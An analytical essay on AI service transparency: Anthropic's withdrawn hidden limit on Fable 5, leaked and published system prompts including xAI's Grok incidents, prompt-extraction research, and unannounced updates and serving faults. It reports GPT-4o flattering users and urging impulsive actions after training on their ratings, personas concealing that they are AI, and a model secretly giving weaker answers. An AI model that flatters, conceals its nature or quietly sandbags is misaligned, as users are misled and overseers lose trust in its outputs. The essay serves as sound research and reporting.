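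Better evidence supports the claim that visible safeguards need to be robust. Mowshowitz reports that the UK AI Security Institute got past the cybersecurity safeguards within a few hours for a single request and within two days for longer tasks. But 2,000 submissions to a private contest produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Later in June the US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". None of this shows that the notices helped anyone get past the safeguards.

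The hidden limit was to affect 0.03 percent of traffic, while up to 5 percent of sessions involved a visible fallback. These figures are hard to compare because one session can contain many requests and the safeguards covered different subjects. Like OpenAI's figure for Codex, neither measures how many of the affected requests were harmless.

### Whom the secrecy would have misled

Anthropic disclosed that the policy existed but hid each use of it. A company that trains frontier models probably has staff who read system cards, so it would have known to distrust Fable 5's answers about training. A student or small research group was more likely to have read only the launch post, or neither document.

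The launch post could mislead readers. Anthropic wrote that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". This was not true of sessions with weakened answers, which also had no fallback. A user who knew that Anthropic announced its cybersecurity and biology switches had good reason to assume that an answer without a notice was at full strength.

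A graduate student might ask Fable 5 why a training program runs slowly on 64 machines and get advice that does not help. The problem may be hard, random sampling may have produced a bad answer, or Anthropic's limit may have weakened the answer. Suppose that Fable 5 gives poor answers to 10 percent of such questions at full strength and 60 percent under the limit, and that the limit affects 1 question in 100. Out of 10,000 questions, 990 would get poor answers at full strength and 60 would get poor answers from the weakened model. A student who blamed the limit for a poor answer would be wrong about 94 percent of the time, but could not rule it out in any particular case.

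The student might then spend days debugging, or give up on a sound method because of bad advice. With a notice, the student could have asked another model the same question within a minute, and could have reported a false alarm. Without notices, Anthropic would also have missed these reports, which it needed to find out whether its classifier was as precise as it believed.

The limit would also have harmed people whose requests never triggered it. Mowshowitz argues that if users worried about sabotage in 3 percent of their queries, this would do far more harm than a visible switch in 0.3 percent of them. These percentages are illustrative, but many people on Twitter did insist that the true rate must be well above 0.03 percent, and they had no simple way to check because there were no notices to count.

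Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company uses training to inhibit some answers without telling users. This weakens the objection that a limit is wrong simply because it is invisible. But training changes the model for everyone, so outside researchers can study its effects. The limit on Fable 5 depended on how a classifier judged each request, so a researcher whose questions did not trigger the limit would have tested a stronger model than the one that answered the student.

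### The reversal and the rewritten card

Anthropic dropped the hidden limit within 48 hours of the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In the statement Willison reproduces, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to remove this category of refusals altogether. Lambert wrote that the change addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

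In the revised card, Anthropic set out what happens when any of Fable 5's fallback classifiers flags a request:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the latest Opus model answers, and the app notifies the user which model handled the request.
- In the Messages API, which developers' programs use, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason for the refusal, with a category that software can read. Developers can write their own code to try another model, or they can opt in to server-side fallback, in which Anthropic passes the request to a designated model and records the switch in the response.
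- In some other Claude interfaces, the switch to Opus is automatic and customers cannot turn it off. The interface emits a "session event", a record that software can detect.

Only the rule for the apps guarantees that the person asking sees a notice.

Anthropic listed the edits in a changelog dated 11 June. It rewrote Section 1.5, which describes the safeguards, removing the three methods and the estimates of 0.03 and 0.1 percent. It also deleted a footnote about how far models with the earlier safeguards behave as their developers intend (their alignment). The footnote was in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Mowshowitz noticed a tension between treating this as a risk and deliberately restricting such research.

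The title page still has the date 9 June, so a reader who skips the changelog could mistake the visible safeguards for the original ones. In Section 7.6, Anthropic does state that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that it has since replaced that version. It adds that Mythos 5 expressed a preference for the new version but still had some concerns. The wording of the original policy survives mainly in the passages that Willison, Lambert and others copied.

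### Fable's safeguards after June

Anthropic has since shown that it can narrow a visible safeguard after release. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). At least in biology, much of the overblocking that Anthropic had hoped to avoid through secrecy was temporary.

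Cybersecurity safeguards have been slower to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model was more capable, and it expected to keep blocking some harmless work.

It is less clear whether the rule on frontier model development still applies. The summary and introduction of the Fable 5.1 card name biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects but do not mention AI model development. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, also names only cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in its more permissive safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity".

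Anthropic may have dropped the rule, or it may have kept it and left it out of these short descriptions. If the rule from the revised June card still applies, a researcher who asks Fable 5.2 in the Claude app for help with a pretraining pipeline will see a notice whenever an Opus model answers instead.

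## What leaked, published and tested system prompts show

Prompt modification, one of the three methods Anthropic named for weakening Fable 5, is also how companies usually shape a chatbot. They write system prompts in ordinary language, so anyone who obtains one can read it. Many have leaked, and a few companies publish theirs. These prompts are good evidence of what a company wanted from its model, but weaker evidence of what the model did.

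### What the prompts contain

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) sorted the contents of 1,309 system prompts into seven topics: the model's role or persona, its abilities and subject area, its tone and format, safety and legal rules, the tools and software around it, general values such as objectivity, and the quality of its answers. In prompts for chatbots built for one job, more than 40 percent of the passages were about the persona, compared with more than 25 percent in prompts for general-purpose products. General-purpose prompts more often described tools and operating conditions.

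These proportions describe the prompts that researchers can get, which may differ from those in most commercial products. One online collection of custom chatbots supplied 1,107 of the prompts, and only 32 came from official sources. Anthropic's nine published prompts averaged 11,714 characters, or about 2,000 words, while 17 templates from Microsoft's Azure service averaged 616 characters. Some prompts include an instruction to keep the rest secret, as the Azure template does, and some include facts about the user. In December 2024, the prompt for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location, according to Willison.

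One sentence in a system prompt can change an answer in ways the user would not trace to an instruction. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which Willison quotes, include "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", unless the question clearly calls for them. A user could not infer this rule from an answer that doesn't mention them. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode largely from a prompt it had written with teachers, which includes the line "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." A student who asks for the solution to a homework problem gets hints and questions instead.

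A fact about the user can also change a model's answer when it appears in the system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann et al., 2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe heterosexual people. When the user's message included "I am a Christian", the description was secular. When the system prompt included "You are talking to a Christian", the model described heterosexuality as "part of God's design for human relationships".

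### Grok in February, May and July 2025

xAI offers Grok in its own app and as an account that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Three times in 2025, xAI blamed a change to the system prompt for a public embarrassment.

In February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, users found the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in its system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had added it without asking for approval. He said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI did not try to stop Grok from revealing its prompt, and Babuschkin took the quick discovery as a sign that this openness worked.

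The instruction did not fully control Grok's answers. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok revealed the instruction but still named Musk as "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. After xAI removed the line, Euronews found that Grok named Musk outright. Grok named Musk in both cases, so a user who saw only the answers would have had little reason to suspect a hidden instruction.

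The May episode was more conspicuous because Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had not asked about it. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the reply bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person who made it bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten its reviews, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

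Publishing the prompt let outsiders follow the next changes, but it also misled some of them. Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that xAI updated the public prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The line required such claims to be well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison's best guess was that this line and another in the published prompt had caused the problem. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July.

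xAI's own investigation blamed different instructions. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which ones cause a behavior, and identified three lines. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, xAI said, these lines led Grok to reinforce it.

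xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into such behavior. Both may be right. The ablations are evidence that Grok would not have behaved this way without the three lines, but they don't show that a model with stronger safety training would have behaved this way with them.

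A week later xAI fixed a problem with Grok 4, which sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when users asked for its opinion. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said. On this account, the prompt didn't instruct Grok to do this, so no one could have found the problem by reading it. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

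### Whether the published prompt is the one in use

xAI's July statement is direct evidence that published and running prompts can differ. Willison could not find the line about offending people anywhere in the history of the published prompts. For 16 hours, then, the bot on X ran with at least one instruction that readers of the repository could not see. They could see a different line that looked like a plausible cause.

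A repository's history records when a company uploaded each version of a text, but not what its servers put before a user's message. xAI updated its repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use. This would prevent forgotten updates, but the repository holds templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, and publishing them might still miss instructions that other software adds later. A copy of the finished prompt would be better evidence, though the public would still have to trust xAI to publish the right one.

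Users can check more when the program that adds the prompt is open source and runs on their own computer. OpenAI's Codex command-line program and Mistral's Vibe are open source, and in 2026 xAI released the code of its coding tool Grok Build. Willison found the main system prompt in that code. A programmer can read the instructions in the code and compare them with what the program sends. The provider can still add text after the request arrives. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's interface for developers, and the model returned the right date. A model has no clock, so hidden text must have supplied the date.

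### What companies publish

Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024 (Willison, 2024). Readers can compare versions to find changes that ordinary users would probably miss. Within months, for example, Anthropic went from allowing some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to barring "graphic sexual or violent creative writing content". In November 2025 it added a line to several prompts saying that Claude need not apologize to people who insult it.

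Anthropic's collection has large gaps. It left out the versions used with web search and, as Willison found in May 2025, the descriptions of Claude's tools. Tool instructions can determine when a chatbot searches the web or opens a file, so a reader of the published text may not be able to tell why Claude searched for one question and answered another from memory. Anthropic notes that updates to the app prompts do not apply to its developer interface. The page also does not show the instructions that other companies write for products built on Claude.

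The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts for their leading systems. It found no such transparency from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Unlike Anthropic's pages, xAI's repository also included text that xAI inserts before requests from developers' programs.

xAI's position was less clear in 2026. In April, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its chat products, so he either left out xAI's repository or discounted it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, lists system prompts among the company's safeguards against misuse but does not promise to publish them. OpenAI publishes its instructions for Codex but not those for ChatGPT, which far more people use.

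### Experiments on placement and bias

In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested whether a model treats a fact about the user differently when it is in the system prompt. They used six commercial models from 2024 and 50 labels for groups of people, such as "socialist", "Muslim" or "union leader". In the first experiment, they told a model which group the user belonged to and asked it to describe each of the 50 groups in 200 words. Repeating this for all 50 kinds of user gave 2,500 descriptions per model for each placement of the user's label. A second program scored how negative each description was.

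If s(i, j) is the negativity of the description of group j written for audience i, the bias score for group j is

B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j),

where the maximum and minimum are over all audiences. If the description of centrists scores 0.7 for the audience that gets the most negative version and 0.2 for the one that gets the least negative, B is 0.5. The researchers averaged B over all groups and subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive result means that descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt identified it.

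| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |

The difference was positive for every model except GPT-4o mini, where it was close to zero, and each developer's larger model had the larger difference. When told in the system prompt that the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help maintain economic inequality. For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists lack courage. When the users stated these identities in their own messages instead, it gave both a neutral description of centrists as people who draw ideas from left and right.

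In the second experiment, models ranked four cases in each of 40 decisions, such as who should get an organ transplant first. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. For four cases without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1. In one transplant example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. One of the six pairs changed order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The model also switched to a stereotyped dialect in the second answer. Across all the decisions, five of the six models produced rankings further from the neutral baseline when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

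The study does not isolate the effect of placement as cleanly as its title suggests. The system prompts that identified the user also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The user messages contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist", and the system prompt was then the usual "You are a helpful assistant". Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra instruction rather than from where the identity was stated. The bias score also depends on the two most extreme audiences for each group, so one odd description can raise it. Still, a deployer could easily write such an instruction, and a user who received the hostile account of centrists would have no way to know that another user had received a neutral one.

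### Experiments on whether models obey

A published instruction is useful to readers only if the model follows it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested how often models admit to being an AI when a system prompt gives them a persona. In role-play, longer persona descriptions made models less likely to admit it, even when the prompt didn't cover how to answer such questions. When adversarial prompts began with "Always disclose you are AI when asked", models still disclosed less than 25 percent of the time, and often never.

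Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on what system prompts can achieve and found many contradictory claims. Some papers reported that stating values explicitly made unsafe answers less common. Others reported that models lost track of instructions in long conversations, changed their answers when the instructions came in a different order, or followed a user's lower-priority instruction over the system prompt. The review does not pool measurements, so it gives no overall rate at which models follow system prompts. Its findings do undermine the common assumptions that a reader can infer a company's intent from a system prompt and use the prompt to predict the model's behavior.

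### How reliably outsiders can recover a hidden prompt

Some papers in the same review report consistently high success in extracting hidden prompts from many models, and output filters often fail to prevent it. Others describe defensive instructions that keep most of the text secret. In a laboratory, researchers can write the hidden prompt themselves and check the extracted text against it. They usually don't have the original prompt for a commercial product, so they can't be sure that the text they extract is accurate.

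Asking for a system prompt repeatedly can help show whether the extracted text is real. Willison asked ChatGPT for its study mode prompt in several ways, got the same answer each time, and concluded that the text was likely real because a model inventing it would probably have varied it. But matching answers do not prove that the text is complete, since an instruction to conceal or alter a passage could affect every attempt.

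Tommy Hughes extracted what appeared to be GPT-5's hidden prompt for developers, including a wordiness setting of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not reproduce the extraction, but found similar wording in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 about the setting, using the leak's unusual word "oververbosity", the model answered "about 3/10". This evidence makes the setting more credible but does little to confirm the rest of the leaked text.

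A refusal can be misleading too. In July 2025 an anonymous subscriber reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not reveal its prompt and that its replies confirmed an instruction not to. Willison first took this as a departure from xAI's openness, then added that a display fault might have hidden the text. When another user obtained a prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, Willison noted that it might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, retrieved through a web search. No one outside xAI could tell which explanation was right.

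### The case for secrecy and the replies to it

Companies keep prompts secret partly to protect their know-how and safety rules. Copying is a reasonable concern, because a competitor that obtained the study mode prompt, for example, could quickly try the same instructions on another model. Another concern is confidentiality, since prompts can contain details of a client's systems and its users' roles.

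Suppose an airline's prompt allows its chatbot to offer refunds of up to $200 without a manager's approval. A customer who reads this will ask for $200, so the airline has a good reason to hide the figure. But the extraction research suggests that the prompt is a poor place to hide it. The airline would be safer if separate software enforced the limit and the model was never given the figure. Determined people can often extract a prompt, so secrecy mostly keeps it from ordinary users, who don't try.

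Some AI companies have published their prompts, which also weakens the general case for secrecy. Anthropic has published much of its core prompt since 2024, and xAI released its prompts under a license that lets others reuse them. Publication could still harm some deployers, because Anthropic's and xAI's main assets are their models, while a small company may have little besides its prompt that a competitor could not buy.

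A company could instead publish a summary. *Who Controls the Conversation?* includes a survey of 109 people. In it, 89 percent wanted some transparency about system prompts, although 73 percent accepted that publishing them carried security risks. Only 27 percent chose full disclosure and 23 percent chose a summary, a difference of about four people, which is too small to show that users prefer one to the other. The participants also used AI often, 44 percent of them at least daily. Many wanted the information at particular moments, including when they first used a product (60 percent) and after an update (55 percent).

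A useful summary would cover the rules that affect the content of answers: subjects the chatbot avoids, sources it ignores, products it favors, viewpoints it takes and facts about the user that it considers. The airline could disclose that its chatbot recommends only its own flights without revealing the refund limit. An honest summary of Grok's prompt in February 2025 would have mentioned the rule about sources critical of Musk and Trump. But the employee who added that rule had not asked for approval, so someone writing a summary might not have known about it. Users found the rule because they could read the prompt.

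## Unannounced updates, serving faults and lost context

In August 2025, some requests to Claude went to the wrong servers. Neither the system prompt nor the model's weights had caused the problem, so even a complete and current system prompt would not have warned the people affected. Anthropic needed weeks to find the cause in its own systems.

A provider can change a model's serving software, as well as its weights and configuration, without changing the model's name. This software divides the model's calculations among many chips and picks each token. OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent in 2026, partly by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite some of this code. Such changes are meant to leave the answers as good as before. A change that unintentionally makes answers worse is a fault, and faults can arise in the weights, the configuration or the serving software.

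The best evidence about these changes comes from reports that providers publish after complaints. A provider's engineers, unlike its customers, can see which server handled a request, undo a change, and run the old and new versions side by side. But the provider chooses which incidents to write up, and outsiders usually have to trust its figures.

### New weights under an old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new weights under the existing name GPT-4o. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

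OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers on several measures, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI believed something like this had happened, though it also suspected other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

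OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the model's flattery, so it was poorly suited to detecting it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company launched the model because of the trial users' reactions.

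By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a corrective instruction. A user who got a flattering answer on Saturday and a more restrained one on Monday could not have known whether OpenAI had changed the model or only its instructions.

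OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. After this update, it promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the company's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for a time. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so customers using the same model can depend on different hardware and software.

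The first fault began on 5 August. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens, and these servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests. Unlike the deliberate routing at OpenAI, this misrouting was accidental, and the requests still went to Sonnet 4. The fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent.

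About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the incident. The affected share of traffic could have been much smaller because, as with the false alarms in Codex, the risk adds up for heavy users. A 1 percent chance per conversation becomes about 30 percent after 36 conversations. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could be affected repeatedly while a colleague saw nothing unusual. The share of traffic sent to the wrong type of server peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

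On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring some servers that used Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

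The third fault was in the software that picks each token. Before drawing a token at random, Anthropic's servers discard the least likely candidates, keeping only those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The servers used an approximate sorting method to find the most likely candidates quickly. In late August engineers rewrote this code and removed a workaround from December 2024 that they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, and without it the sorting method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

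Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the sorting method drops the first one, the server rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25, and the model cannot output the most likely token. The answer is wrong even though the weights are unchanged and produced the right probabilities. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

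Anthropic confirmed that this bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as well. The repair replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which altered the service slightly, and Anthropic warned that a few developers might need to readjust their sampling settings.

### Why tests and complaints did not settle the matter sooner

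Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. On 12 September it announced in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and taken steps to address each. It published the full report on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

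Anthropic's tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The tests were also too noisy. Suppose a model normally solves 80 percent of the 500 tasks in a test, but only 60 percent of those sent to a faulty server. If 0.8 percent of requests go to such a server, the average score falls by 0.16 points. Nobody would notice, because chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points from one run to the next. In the worst hour, when the share was 16 percent, the average would fall by 3.2 points, which could still go unnoticed in a single run. A test on a separate server would not pass through the faulty routing, and Anthropic later decided to test continuously on the systems that customers use.

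The complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults overlapped and each caused different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also made examples harder to find, because they limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Even when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had looked routine.

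Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, a common suspicion among users. The report gives a detailed alternative explanation for this period, with dates and technical causes that would be awkward to invent, but it cannot rule out deliberate reductions at other times. Users who said Claude was getting worse were right, whatever reason they suspected.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

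Seven months later, after more than a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published a second report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces the complaints to the software around the model. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort, with much shorter waits for most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the program, and users could switch back with a command, but most kept the new default. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

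A fault followed on 26 March. When Claude works through a programming task, the program normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits at the next step. Anthropic also stores the processed text of recent conversations temporarily, to reuse calculations. After an hour without activity, the stored copy was gone, and the whole conversation had to be processed again when the user resumed. Anthropic meant to reduce this reprocessing by deleting old reasoning once, at that point.

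Because of a bug, the program instead deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every later turn of the session. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix a login error, goes to lunch, and comes back 70 minutes later. Before the break, Claude tried one repair and rejected it because it would break password resets. The edits are still in the conversation, but the reason for rejecting the repair is gone, so Claude may try it again. With each further message, Claude also loses the reasons for its newer decisions. Users reported such forgetfulness and repetition. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected.

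Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments had also made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions of the command-line program. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

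The last change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

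A drop of 3 percent on one test would be hard for any one person to notice, and it probably explains fewer of the complaints than the missing reasoning does. Anthropic did not publish what share of sessions the reasoning bug affected, so it is uncertain how much each of the three changes mattered relative to the others.

### An investigation that found no single cause

Similar complaints about Codex increased around the release of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, and OpenAI investigated them in October. The Codex team reported that it had found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

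The team found smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in the sampling software made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25 percent of sessions. One example answer began in English and ended in Korean. People were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and more sessions were running long enough for the program to summarize them, which made the model less accurate.

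The team also ruled out other possible causes. It tested two months of changes to the prompt and found no decline. It discovered that its software had begun adding two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, and concluded that they made no difference. During the search it removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more.

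Finding no large fault is weaker evidence than finding a particular bug, because the team could have missed something. But some people who thought the model had changed could plausibly have been noticing the effects of their own longer conversations and more complicated setups.

### What a dated snapshot fixes

Developers can avoid receiving new weights by specifying a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", the version of GPT-4o from 6 August 2024. A program that specified this version would not have received the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o's responses flattering. Dated versions also let researchers compare a model over time, as they did when they tested how GPT-4 had changed between March and June 2023.

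A dated model name does not fix the rest of the service. The provider can still move the snapshot to other chips, rewrite the code that picks tokens, change its filters or add text to the request. Naming a dated version of Sonnet 4 would not have helped in August 2025, because the faults occurred without any change to the weights. Developers can keep new defaults from affecting some other settings, including the system prompt and the reasoning effort, by stating them in every request. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also lets developers choose whether the model sees its reasoning from earlier turns, and returns a field that shows which choice took effect. A field like this could help a developer catch a fault such as the one in Claude Code.

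Chat app users have less control. According to OpenAI, "Latest" in ChatGPT's newest menu meant GPT-6.2 for most settings in early December 2026, while users with an older menu got GPT-6. Users who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol kept it. On its help page for business customers, OpenAI warns that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer models roll out. Choosing a version by name is more stable than choosing "Latest", but it is not the same as choosing a dated snapshot, as the GPT-4o update showed.

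### How text drops out of a conversation

An answer can also get worse without any change by the provider if the conversation outgrows the context window. The software counts everything that shares the window, which, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, includes the input, the answer and any reasoning the model does before answering.

Next, the software reserves room for the answer. OpenAI's *Class RealtimeTruncation*, part of the documentation for live conversations, gives the example of a model with a window of about 32,000 tokens and a maximum answer of 4,096 tokens. That model can hold 28,224 tokens of conversation before truncation begins.

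If the input is too long, the software has to reject it, cut it or shorten it. OpenAI's main developer interface rejects the request with an error by default. Developers can choose automatic truncation instead, which OpenAI describes as dropping items from the beginning of the conversation. The oldest messages often contain the user's original instructions, so a chatbot told at the start to write in British English may begin using American spellings once that instruction is dropped.

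The documentation is inconsistent about what is removed first. *Class Response.Truncation*, from another version of OpenAI's software library, describes automatic truncation as removing items from the middle. In a 100-message conversation, that could preserve the opening instructions but lose decisions made halfway through. Truncation may also begin at a different point from the documented one. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that inputs above roughly 75,000 tokens were being cut to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models involved. This is a single report, and the cause is unclear.

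Developers sometimes have a reason to cut more of a conversation than necessary. Removing the oldest message changes the beginning of the request, so the server can no longer reuse its stored calculations. If the software removes just enough text to fit, it may have to cut again every turn. Removing a larger block makes cuts less frequent and saves money, but the model loses more of the conversation at once.

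Compaction replaces old text with a summary. When Codex has nearly filled the context window, it asks the model to summarize the conversation, clears the window, and starts again with the summary as the first message. Cutting removes some passages and leaves the rest word for word, while a summary may keep the gist of everything but lose details anywhere. Each further compaction can lose more details. If each summary had a 90 percent chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail would survive five summaries only 59 percent of the time. In OpenAI's tests, Codex became less accurate as the number of compactions in a session increased, and the team changed the program to avoid summarizing summaries.

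A developer may not be able to check what the summary contains. When compaction runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI returns the result as an encrypted item.

### A contract with its last pages missing

Suppose an app has a context window of 32,000 tokens. The system prompt and stored memories take up 8,000, and the app reserves 4,000 for the answer, which leaves 20,000. A user uploads a contract of 25,000 tokens, or about 39 pages. Even without counting the user's short question, 5,000 tokens do not fit. The app keeps the beginning of the file and drops the last eight pages.

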